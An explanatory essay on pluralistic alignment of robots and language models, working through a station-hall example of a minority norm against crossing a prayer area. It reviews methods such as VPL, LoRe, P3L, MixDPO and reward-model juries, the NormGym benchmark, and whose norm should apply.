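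Language models can help with such discussions. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues trained a model to predict individuals' preferences and used it to generate consensus statements. A later system, called the Habermas Machine in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, mediates by drafting a group statement from participants' written opinions, collecting their criticisms and revising the draft. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterward.

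According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases and judged them clearer and better at presenting the majority's position. But the two sets of statements did not differ significantly in how far they included the minority's position. Less disagreement is also not always good for a minority, since it can come from the minority giving way.

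*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation, including the relationships between participants. This matters in practice for norms too, because people who have agreed on a rule face to face know that the others know about it, and Bicchieri's conditions for a norm require such shared expectations. A statement is also easier to adjust than a route, because it can mention both sides' concerns, while the robot has to go one way or the other.

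### Letting a simulated jury vote

Negotiating every decision would take too long, so some researchers replace the participants with models of them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds a jury of reward models, each representing one person. A language model proposes several answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values in the population change, the developers question new people and add models of them to the jury without retraining the language model.

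Freedman tested the jury on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, each described by how much weight they gave to six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority. Freedman set these weights by hand to match broad assumptions about each period. After 20 comparisons from each person, the fitted jurors ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of answers as the people would have. Juries of 30 then voted, under four voting rules, on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

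In seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules usually agreed on a winner. When the jury mixed the centuries equally, they usually agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, the two rules that depend on first choices (plurality and instant runoff) most often elected the answer favored by the 16th-century jury. The two that compare answers in pairs (Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins) most often elected the 20th-century favorite.

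The likely reason is that the 16th-century jurors agreed with one another more than the others did. Their average rank correlation on gender equality was 0.74, compared with 0.08 for the 20th century and 0.50 for the 21st. When only first choices count, a united third of the jury can win if the rest are split. The choice of voting rule therefore matters most for the mixed populations that juries are supposed to serve. The experiment used only three questions and invented jurors, so it cannot show how often this would happen in practice.

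Voting puts the minority in the station hall at a disadvantage because ballots record only the order of the options. Freedman points out that doubling all of a juror's scores leaves that juror's ballot unchanged, so strong objections carry no extra weight. With two routes, all four rules amount to majority voting, and a jury with 6 of its 30 members from the minority would send the robot through the prayer area.

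A third route helps only under some rules. In the earlier example, the route along the edge of the prayer area won under Borda count, but the straight route would win under the other three rules.

The second drawback is that a jury is a sample, so it can miss small groups. A random jury of 30 would almost always include someone from a group that makes up 20% of the population, but if the group made up 2%, about 55% of juries would have no member from it. Designers could reserve a seat for such a group, but one vote in 30 would seldom change the robot's route.

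## Behaving differently for each group or person

A robot that can identify its user can follow different policies for different people. For example, it can cross the prayer area for one customer and go around it for another. To do this, the system estimates what type of user it has, builds a reward function for that user, and acts according to it.

With latent types, the first step uses Bayes' rule, as fitting did. Suppose the station robot has a record of the routes its customers take on foot. If p is the probability that a customer belongs to the minority, that customer's expected penalty is 6p, so the robot should take the detour whenever p is above one-third. It takes the detour for a customer whose only recorded trip was a detour (p = 0.67) and crosses for a customer who detoured twice and crossed once (p = 0.26).

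Sorting people into a few types is too coarse when they differ by degree or in several ways at once. Several newer methods, many built for language models, instead describe each user with a set of continuous numbers.

### A latent vector for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a latent vector z, a list of numbers that summarizes what the user wants. A single reward function r(s, z) then serves everyone, because it takes the vector as an input:

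P(A beats B | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

Nobody observes z, so a second neural network, the encoder, estimates it. The encoder reads a batch of comparisons by one person and returns a probability distribution q over that person's z. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) trains both networks together to maximize, averaged over users,

E[log P(the user's choices | z)] − λ · KL(q(z) ‖ prior)

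The first term rewards vectors that help predict the user's choices. The second penalizes q for differing from a standard bell-shaped prior. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a user's answers reveal little, q should therefore stay close to the prior.

The system trains one policy that also takes the vector z as an input, using values of z drawn at random from the prior. When a new user answers some comparisons, the encoder estimates z, and the policy runs with that value. Because q also measures uncertainty about z, the system can pick the questions whose answers would most reduce that uncertainty. In simulated control tasks, picking questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

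Comparisons do not determine the scale of each user's rewards, and Poddar and colleagues found that differences in scale between users made the shared policy hard to train. They therefore score a situation by the average probability that the user would prefer it to others in the data, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. This is convenient for tastes but understates strong norms, because a penalty of 60 for entering the prayer area would count for hardly more than a penalty of 6.

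In the language-model tests, simulated users judged answers by a single quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. With two kinds of user, VPL built on GPT-2 correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward function. With four kinds, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. VPL still did better when a quarter of a new user's answers were wrong. These tests favored personalization, because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs that all the users agreed on.

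### When the model ignores the vector

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL's vector can carry no information after training. The encoder returns nearly the same distribution for everybody, and the trained reward function ignores the vector. Statisticians call this posterior collapse. Kim and Kim attribute it to noisy comparisons that are hard to compress into one vector, and to a reward network that can already predict most choices from the text alone.

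With four kinds of user, VPL collapsed at all three values of λ and with both language models tested. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as a single reward function's. This failure is particularly bad for a minority because the system still asks people for their preferences and appears to personalize, but applies a pooled norm to all of them.

Kim and Kim detect collapse by creating an opposite user, with every choice reversed. The average of z changes sign for the opposite user unless the model has collapsed, in which case it stays the same. Their method trains the encoder to produce this sign change, and it reached about 62% with four kinds of user.

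A vector that varies between users doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. With two kinds of user and the middle value of λ, around 90% of VPL's vector varied from user to user, but VPL's accuracy with the smaller language model was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the single reward function. Designers should therefore compare a personalized model with a pooled one, preferably group by group.

### Weights over a few shared reward functions

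Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler design. The system learns a small number B of shared reward functions, called a reward basis, and describes each user by a list of weights:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ · R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B · R_B(x, y)

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. The weights cannot be negative, and each user's weights add up to one. Training fits the basis and the weights together from many people's comparisons. For a new user the basis stays fixed, and the system only looks for the weights w that minimize

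Σ log(1 + exp(−w · (R(chosen) − R(rejected))))

This is a small problem with no local optima, so the system can solve it again whenever the user answers another question.

In the station hall, the basis could be the majority's reward function and the minority's. A customer with weight w on the minority's function then has a penalty of 6w. For a customer who detours on two of three trips, the estimated penalty is 2.69 and the weight is 0.45, so the robot goes around. Under the two-type mixture, the same record was probably a slip by a member of the majority, so the robot went across. Which is right depends on whether some customers in the hall object only mildly, and three trips by one customer are not enough to tell.

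The basis also limits which users the system can represent. With these two functions, nobody can have a penalty above 6. Freedman drops the rule against negative weights, so one person can dislike what another likes, but the system still cannot represent a norm that no combination of the shared functions expresses.

Bose and colleagues measured how well the methods predicted the choices of people who had taken no part in training:

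| Data | Answers from each new user | Single reward | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, conversations with people from 75 countries | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The last two rows use data from real people, and in those rows VPL did worse for newcomers than no personalization. LoRe's gain on PRISM is large considering it used only four answers, but its gain on the Reddit summaries is small, perhaps because those workers all had the same fairly narrow judging task.

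### Preference directions without identities

VPL and LoRe need to know which comparisons came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, present a method for simulated robots, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), that can do without this information. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each trace τ into a list of numbers, φ(τ).
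2. For every comparison in the training data, the system subtracts the rejected trace's numbers from the chosen trace's.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions w₁, w₂, … along which these differences vary most. The system keeps each direction and its reverse, since one user may want more of what another wants less of.
4. A new user compares some pairs of traces, and each direction gets a weight according to how well it predicts the answers.
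5. The weighted sum of the directions gives the user's reward function, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

The weight in step 4 is

kᵢ = exp(mean of log σ(wᵢ · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)))) / (the sum of the same expression over all directions)

where σ is the logistic function. Because the formula takes a mean and not a sum, 300 answers give the same weights as three answers with the same average. More answers make the weights steadier without making them more decisive.

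P3L works even though anonymous choices between two options cannot reveal how preferences are distributed, because it barely relies on learning that distribution. Reversing a choice only changes the sign of the difference between the options, and PCA treats a difference and its reverse alike, apart from the average that it subtracts first. The directions therefore mainly reflect how the traces vary, and most of the information about a user's wishes comes from that user's own answers. P3L does not estimate how common a preference is.

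Kalra and colleagues also tested a version that does use identities. It trains the encoder to place traces close together when the same person preferred them.

### What P3L achieved

The experiments used four simulated environments. In the first, a car on a highway can go fast, keep to the right lane or avoid collisions. In the second, an arm reaches for one of four goals. In the third, a humanoid has five objectives, including walking forward and saving energy. In the fourth, a robot arm in a kitchen can open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch or turn a burner knob. Each simulated user cared about exactly one objective. The baselines were VPL and a single reward function.

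The table shows the share of new comparisons that each method predicted correctly, averaged over users and five runs. The number of answers is how many P3L requested from each new user.

| Task | Kinds of user | Answers | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 30 | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching | 4 | 60 | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
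| Humanoid | 5 | 250 | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen | 2 | 15 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 90 | 53.2% | 51.4% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Kitchen | 4 | 180 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

On the reaching task, P3L stayed near 90% with fewer than the 60 answers listed. It also trained much faster than VPL. On the humanoid, the two versions of P3L trained in 7 and 14 seconds, while VPL took about five hours.

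The next table shows how well the resulting policies served their users, measured by average reward in the first three rows and by the share of successful attempts in the kitchen. Offline policies learn only from recorded traces, while online policies practice in the simulator. In the kitchen, every method trained offline.

| Task | Single reward | VPL, offline | VPL, online | P3L, anonymous | P3L, identities |
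|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 4.3 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Reaching | 16.7 | 16.1 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 31.7 |
| Humanoid | −48.4 | −51.3 | −46.2 | −38.8 | −10.5 |
| Kitchen, 2 kinds of user | 27% | 36% | – | 33% | 83% |
| Kitchen, 3 kinds | 18% | 13% | – | 24% | 80% |
| Kitchen, 4 kinds | 0% | 10% | – | 5% | 66% |

In the kitchen, the anonymous version predicted preferences well, but its policies mostly failed to act on them. With three kinds of user, they opened the microwave in 70% of attempts, moved the kettle in 3% and never flipped the switch. Knowing users' identities made little difference to prediction but greatly improved behavior. This gives designers a good reason to collect stable pseudonyms if they can do so with consent.

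Kalra and colleagues then left one kind of user out of the training data and let that user answer 30 comparisons afterward.

| Task and measure | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, accuracy | 42.7% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| Highway, reward | −5.3 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Reaching, accuracy | 42.3% | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| Reaching, reward | 19.6 | 22.7 | 32.6 |

P3L can therefore serve people whose preferences nobody in the training data shared, at least when the recorded traces contain the behavior those people want.

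Kalra and colleagues report that VPL collapsed in the humanoid and kitchen environments. They describe a numerical breakdown in which the encoder began to return invalid values and training failed, unlike the collapse that Kim and Kim found, where training ends normally. Smaller batches of comparisons avoided the breakdown, but VPL then had to estimate each humanoid user's vector from a single comparison, while P3L had 250. The accuracy figures for that task are therefore not a fair comparison of the two methods.

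In the kitchen with two users, VPL did show signs of collapsing into a model that ignores who is asking. The two users always disagreed, so any such model must average 50% accuracy across them. VPL averaged 50.4% with almost no variation between runs, although its accuracy for either user alone varied widely.

The highway user who cared only about avoiding collisions did better under the single reward function (a reward of −6.3) than under P3L with identities (−11.0) or the anonymous version (−20.5). Kalra and colleagues suspect that the recorded traces had too little variety, since that objective produces a signal only when a car crashes. This should worry anyone who wants to use these methods for norms. A norm against entering the prayer area also concerns something that seldom happens, so it will be harder to learn from people's behavior than a preference for speed.

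### When the cost falls on someone else

In all these experiments, the user whose preference the system inferred was also the one affected by the result. This is usually true of tastes. If one customer wants a parcel left at the kiosk and another wants it brought to the platform, the robot can satisfy both, and nobody else has reason to object.

Following each customer's norm about the prayer area is different. If the customers are a cross-section of the hall, a perfectly personalized robot crosses the area on 80% of its deliveries. Its customers lose 0.4 on average, the least they could lose. But most of the people praying aren't its customers, and to them this robot looks the same as one that picks a norm at random for every trip. If the minority made up 5% of customers, the robot would cross on 95% of deliveries. Better inference wouldn't help, because the robot already has each customer's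 norm right.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate two easily confused questions: what a system should do about disagreement, and whose preferences define success. They note that predicting individuals' preferences accurately does not show that a system represents a population. The robot could predict its customers' preferences with 100% accuracy, but that would not show how well it predicts the worshippers' preferences.

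Personalization can still suit a norm when the person it protects is the user. Some customers may belong to a group that expects a greeting before any business. A robot that greets them and skips the greeting for others follows each customer's norm without harming anyone. Poddar and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts away dishes as its user likes. Where the dishes go is a matter of taste for someone who lives alone, but in a shared kitchen the housemates' preferences also matter.

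### Whose norm applies

There are at least four candidates for the norm that the robot should follow in the prayer area.

The first option is to follow the user's norms. Users are the paying customers, and they can say what they want and correct mistakes. Respecting their choices also gives them control over a machine that acts on their behalf. But a customer has no more right to send a robot through a religious service than to walk through it in person, and a customer who sends a robot doesn't have to face the disapproval of the people there.

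The affected person has the strongest moral claim because that person bears the burden, but acting on that claim directly is hard. The robot would have to work out who in the area objects, and guessing people's religion from their appearance would be stereotyping by group label. The people affected may also disagree with one another, in which case the robot would again have to choose one policy for all of them.

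A place can have a norm too. The new employee in Li and colleagues' care home doesn't ask each resident which television channel they prefer. Newcomers learn how things are done there, and everyone can then predict what they will do. This fits Bicchieri's account, in which norms depend on shared expectations. Deciding where the place ends is difficult. In the hall as a whole, 80% of people put no penalty on crossing, but in the prayer area during a service, almost everyone present keeps the norm.

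Finally, the institution that runs the station could set a rule. It can publish the rule, apply it to every delivery company and answer complaints. But it can also favor its own convenience, and a rule it made without consulting the worshippers may be no better than the pooled norm.

The affected people's claim is the best reason for the robot to stay out of this hall, and a rule about the place is the best way to act on that claim. The robot can detect where it is and whether a service is under way far more reliably than what anyone believes. The station should publish the rule, and customers can choose anything the rule leaves open.

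### Learning the norm of a place

If the place decides, a robot new to it has to learn its norm. NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests how well language models do this. It contains 50 norms, deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training text. They fall into four families:

- access, such as a zone that nobody may enter;
- procedure, such as the direction in which to walk around a room;
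- coordination, such as the shape of a queue;
- allocation, such as which door or seat belongs to which social group.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in a community of 6 to 10 agents, itself included, and keeps a written hypothesis about the norm. It then has to complete its own tasks without changing that hypothesis. For tests in the room where the model had learned, the table shows the share of episodes in which it finished the task without a violation.

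| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |

Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. The human score is 88%, but it uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but is a poor guide to how a typical person would do. Most of what the models learned carried over to new rooms, where Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of episodes.

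A ban on walking through a prayer area belongs to the access family, which was the easiest for Opus 5, though the model still failed in three out of ten episodes. The stronger models improved their hypotheses during the first 50 steps and then largely stopped, although they kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. They learned most from their own violations, whereas the human participants said they relied mainly on watching others or on both sources equally. A station robot that learned as these models did would have to disturb a service before it learned the ban.

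Training has helped only a little so far. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. Norms are also easier to learn in NormGym than in a station, since every sanction is public and immediate and the norm never changes. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when told the norm, so for now it would be safer to tell a robot the rule about the prayer area than to leave it to work the rule out.

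### Bounds on personalization

Someone then has to decide which rules users cannot change. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers for language models. In the first, national or international authorities set restrictions that nobody can switch off. In the second, the company that provides the model adds its own restrictions or requirements. In the third, users adjust the model to their liking within the limits set by the other two.

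Kirk and colleagues argue for bounds because personalization can harm both users and others. A model that adapts to its user may reinforce that user's biases, encourage dependence and build a profile from assumptions about the user's identity. Across a society, many such models could deepen divisions, as they fear personalized news and social media feeds have done. Personalizing norms adds another risk, because if every customer's robot confirms that crossing the prayer area is fine, people in the majority may never discover that anyone objects.

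Kirk and colleagues point out that a single standard also imposes somebody's norm. They describe ordinary tuning on human feedback as "implicit personalisation" to the people who happened to supply the feedback, under instructions the developers wrote, and call the result a "tyranny of the crowdworker". These groups typically had fewer than 100 members, mostly in the United States. In one project, five contractors produced half of the data, and in another, about 20 workers produced 80%.

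This reply shows that a system without personalization isn't neutral. The robot trained on pooled demonstrations, which crosses on every trip, imposes the majority's indifference on the worshippers, just as a ban on crossing imposes the worshippers' norm on hurried customers. The reply doesn't show that users should decide everything, because a customer's choice can also impose on people who had no part in it.

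The same objection applies to the bounds, since the majority could write them. A station might require robots to always take the shortest path, and then no customer from the minority could opt out. Narrow bounds reduce this risk. A rule that keeps robots out of the area during services requires a detour of at most 2 per delivery and lets customers choose the route at other hours. The worshippers should help write this rule because they know when the area is in use and what would disturb them, which the delivery records don't show.

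## Keeping minority norms from being lost

A mixture can represent a small group's norm, but the norm can still disappear at several points before the robot acts on it. Suppose the people with a penalty of 6 on crossing the prayer area make up 3% of the station's visitors instead of 20%. The designers record three trips by each of 200 people. On average, six of them belong to this group, and the other 194 put no penalty on crossing.

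### How a mixture loses six people

The sample may contain too few members to begin with. About one in seven random samples of 200 people has three members or fewer. If the designers can get repeated trips from only 50 of the 200 people, there is a 17% chance that those 50 include none of the six.

Repeat trips matter more when the minority is small because a single detour is then weak evidence that someone belongs to it. About 29 people take the detour on their first trip, and 23 of them come from the majority. Someone who takes the detour on the first trip therefore has only a 0.20 probability of belonging to the minority, compared with 0.67 when the minority's share was 20%. For someone who takes the detour on all three trips, the probability is 0.95.

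Even with repeats, the test for the number of types may reject the group. BIC charges 10.6 for the two extra numbers that a second type needs, so the second type has to raise twice the log-likelihood by more than that. For typical counts, the result depends on a handful of people:

| Members among the 200 | Gain from a second type | Types that BIC selects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 2, barely |
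| 6 | 19.3 | 2 |

A Dirichlet process has a similar bias toward large types. The prior odds against opening a new type are 194 to 1 here, up from 80 to 1 in the earlier example. One person's three detours now give the new type a probability of only 0.43 if its penalty is unknown. The six people's 18 detours together would favor a separate type by more than 4,000 to 1, even after allowing for the prior. But a sampler like Choi and Kim's moves one trace at a time, so it can be slow to start the new type. Proposing to move several similar people at once would help.

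The second type may also capture a difference unrelated to the norm. Separating the six raises the log-likelihood by about 10. If the traces also record walking speed, splitting the majority into fast and slow walkers might make each person's record 10% more probable, which raises the log-likelihood by 18. With two types, EM would then reach a higher likelihood by splitting the majority and leaving the six in one of the halves. The designers can reduce this risk by allowing extra types and fitting only the parts of the trace that the norm could affect.

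Finally, the fit may group the six people correctly but get their penalty wrong. There is a 72% chance that all 18 of their trips are detours, in which case the best-fitting penalty is infinite. If one trip is a crossing, the estimate drops to 4.8. With either estimate, the robot stays out of the prayer area while the detour costs 2. But if a barrier raised that cost to 5, a robot following the group's norm would cross if it used the 4.8 estimate, even though the true penalty is 6.

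### Norms that behavior hides

These calculations assume that people act on their norms, but a small group has reasons not to. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification and defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran uses it to explain revolutions that nobody anticipated. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak, so if the opposition appears to grow even slightly, a government that seemed unshakeable can lose its support.

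Suppose that members of the minority are embarrassed to be seen walking around the prayer area in the station hall, and that this adds 4 to their loss from the detour. Their total loss from going around is then 6, the same as from crossing, so they take the detour half the time. On average, fewer than one of the six would take it on all three trips. Even a designer who knew who the members were would estimate their penalty at 2 and conclude that they didn't mind which way the robot went.

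Hiding can also weaken the norm, because members who never see one another comply may lose the shared expectations it depends on. Kuran's argument suggests that open compliance can also spread quickly. If a few people began to walk around openly, others might join them, and a robot trained on last year's traces would be out of date.

*Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) reports experiments in which people's decisions were influenced by both their own preferences and what they learned from others. In its model, people with very strong preferences don't respond to social information. The members whose traces reveal a hidden norm are therefore likely those who hold it most strongly, and a penalty estimated from them alone would be too high for the rest.

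The designers could compare the same people's routes when the hall is crowded and when it is nearly empty, or ask them in private. Survey researchers also use list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list apply to them. Half the people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two averages estimates the share of people it applies to. List experiments work poorly for very small groups. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, a survey would need about 18,000 people for a share of 3% to be two standard errors above zero. The method also doesn't identify anyone, which is an advantage when people have a reason to hide.

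A norm can also be missing from the traces because the situation it covers is rare. Suppose the six people keep out of the area only during funerals, and 5% of trips coincide with one. There is then a 40% chance that none of their 18 trips coincides with a funeral. Observing each member three times during a funeral would take about 60 ordinary trips per person. Recording during funerals, or asking people what they would do, takes far less time.

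### Borrowing from everyone's data

If the designers know who belongs to the group but have little data on it, they can estimate part of its reward function from other people. Mukherjee and colleagues, whose shared features improved on max-min training when the minority was very small, write each group's reward weights as

θ = B · w

B is a set of K shared features learned from everyone's comparisons, and w is the group's K weights on those features. If K is much smaller than the number of original features, the small group's data only has to determine a few weights.

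When each group has a separate reward function, the bound on a group's error depends on how many comparisons that group supplied, so a group with 3% of the comparisons has a bound nearly six times as large as it would have with the whole dataset. For shared features, Mukherjee and colleagues state a bound that depends only on the size of the whole dataset. Taken literally, this can't be right, because it would guarantee good estimates for a group that supplied no comparisons. More plausibly, everyone's data improves the estimate of B, while the group's own data still limits the estimate of w.

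The experiments support a more modest benefit. The next table shows how often a method's output scored higher under the minority's scoring rule than the output of a model trained on the true reward functions.

| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Math, max-min | Math, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
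| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The advantage on reviews at 5% is tiny. On math, max-min did much better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that chance differences between training runs account for some of the gaps.

The method is meant to protect whichever group is worst off. In the dialogue test, that group was the majority, and with a 1% minority, shared features lowered the majority's average score from −0.12 to −0.33 while raising the minority's from −0.04 to 0.02.

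In these tasks, the groups also shared a preference for short reviews or correct answers. In the station hall, everyone dislikes extra distance, so data from the other 194 people can help estimate how much the six worshippers dislike a detour. That data can't help estimate the worshippers' penalty on the prayer area, because the other people have no such penalty. Sharing features therefore helps estimate the parts of a reward function that are not specific to the minority's norm.

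Another approach starts from the majority's model and adjusts it. *PAFO* (2026) treats a reward model trained on mixed data as majority-oriented and continues training a copy on each minority's data. This requires group labels, and a copy trained on six people could easily learn their individual habits. A small group's preferences can also lose influence later, when developers train the language model itself. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) therefore judges each answer relative to the rewards of its own preference group, so that differences between groups' rewards don't weaken the effect of a minority's feedback.

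### Letting the strength of preferences vary

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to preserve subgroup preferences without group labels. Ordinary DPO uses one value of β, the consistency parameter, for everyone. MixDPO draws β from a distribution, whose shape it learns along with the model:

P(A beats B) = average over β of 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

They tested two families of distributions, lognormal and gamma, on comparisons from PRISM. For each subgroup by age, gender, education and employment, they measured the margin by which the trained model made preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. Both versions had a higher average margin across subgroups than DPO. But a model can raise its average margin by becoming more confident about comparisons it already got right, so this doesn't show that it got more of the minority's choices right.

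Results for overall quality were mixed. When the language model Pythia-2.8B was trained on PRISM, its win rate against a baseline was 51.1% with DPO, 59.6% with the lognormal version and 62.3% with the gamma version. In a fuller set of results in the paper, the gamma version's gain over DPO was 5.3 points instead of 11.2. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the gamma version did much worse than DPO, scoring 58.2% compared with 69.3%.

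The larger problem for norms is that Imai and colleagues' model lets people differ in how strongly they prefer an option, but not in which option they prefer. Since β is always positive, everyone in the model is more likely to choose the option with the higher shared score. If that option is crossing, no value of β gives anyone more than a 50% chance of taking the detour, but the six people take it 98% of the time.

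The gamma version can even reduce the influence of minority norms. Under DPO, a comparison that strongly contradicts the learned scores has a nearly constant influence on the model. Averaging over a gamma distribution makes that influence shrink as the contradiction grows. This is useful when the comparison is a mistake, but not when it comes from a minority norm.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapts a global reward model to each country, but deliberately gives less weight to local judgments that the global model strongly disagrees with, on the assumption that they are more likely to be errors. That may be reasonable for small differences in taste, but with norms, strong disagreement with the majority is often the clearest sign that a group has a norm of its own. Checking whether the disagreement persists across repeated choices is a better way to tell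 whether it is noise.

### Choosing whose feedback to collect

All of these methods work with the data they are given, and it may be more effective to collect better data. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spend a limited budget of human labels when a language model guesses the rest. For each person, U measures how accurate the current labels are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking that person about one more comparison has a value of approximately

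(s / M) · w · (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Here s is the squared error that the answer is expected to remove, M is the number of comparisons per person, and w is a fixed weight that can favor a chosen group. The constant ε is 0.5 in the experiments. When ρ is 1, the last factor disappears, leaving only the expected improvement and the fixed weight. Lower values of ρ give more weight to people whose labels are currently poor. At ρ = −5, someone at 0.77 counts 26% more than someone at 0.82.

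The method always asks the question with the highest value. The table shows how accurate the labels were for simulated people from Africa after humans supplied 20% of the labels. The chosen group was a random tenth of the people.

| How the questions were chosen | Everyone | Worst-off 10% | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
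| By value, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By value, double weight for the group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Choosing questions well helped everyone, and the extra weight then helped the chosen group while hurting others slightly. Others were hurt more without the concern for poorly served people. With ρ = 1, doubling the group's weight improved its labels by 9 to 10 points across four datasets, but the group took more than a third of the budget.

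These priorities had little effect on the trained language models. With double weight and ρ = −5, training on the selected labels recovered 75% to 86% of the average gain from a full set of true labels. But when Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the priorities on two datasets, each measure of accuracy varied by at most 0.13 percentage points for people in the training data.

The method can also miss a norm that no model has learned, because it estimates s by comparing the base model's prediction with those of other language models. If all of them give a worshipper a 12% chance of taking the detour, the estimated error is 0.11 but the true error is 0.76, so the method would be unlikely to ask.

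The station's designers can use a simpler version of the same idea by recording more people when the group is likely to be there. If the group makes up 30% of visitors around a service, recording 20 extra people then would add about six members and double the number in the data. The designers would then have to correct for the extra sampling when they estimate how common the norm is.

### Demographic groups and inferred groups

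Age, religion and nationality are usually weak predictors of what an individual will do. Defining groups by them may still seem easier than inferring groups from behavior, because demographic groups have clear names and designers can check whether a sample includes them.

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which many people judged whether texts were offensive. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgments of the same text. People agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and sharing a demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

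Demographics were more useful for predicting averages than individual judgments. When Wang and colleagues had language models reason about people's demographic profiles, the mean squared error in predicting a whole population's judgment fell from 0.191 to 0.128, while balanced accuracy for individuals stayed at 59%. Individual quirks cancel out in an average, so small differences between groups are easier to detect.

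*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared demographic traits with a unique code for each person as ways to predict the judgments of 2,614 people on five tasks. Traits improved predictions a little, and codes improved them much more. Neither helped with people who were absent from the training data. Traits helped mainly when a person's combination of them was unique and so identified that person, as a code does. Designers who want to know an individual's norm should therefore collect some of that person's choices.

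Treating a group average as a fact about its members is called the ecological fallacy, and *Beyond Consensus* warns against it in this setting. Suppose 20 of the 200 people in the station hall share a visible trait, including all six who have the norm. If the designers fit one penalty to the 20, they get 1.5. That wrongly attributes an objection to the 14 people without the norm, and it is still too low to make the robot go around for the other six.

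Groups inferred from behavior avoid this mistake but may have no social meaning. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking that an inferred group is stable when the data are resampled and that it predicts answers to new questions. They consider explicit traits most defensible for defining and auditing the population a system should represent. The designers can therefore use behavior to find the norm, then use traits that people volunteered to check whom the sample and the model leave out.

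### An audit for small groups

An overall score reflects almost nothing about how well a model predicts six people in 200. The table shows how often a model would predict the right route with that group's norm lost and with it recovered, assuming the model could tell which group each person belonged to.

| | Majority | Minority | All trips | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm lost | 88% | 2% | 85% | 45% |
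| Norm recovered | 88% | 98% | 88% | 93% |

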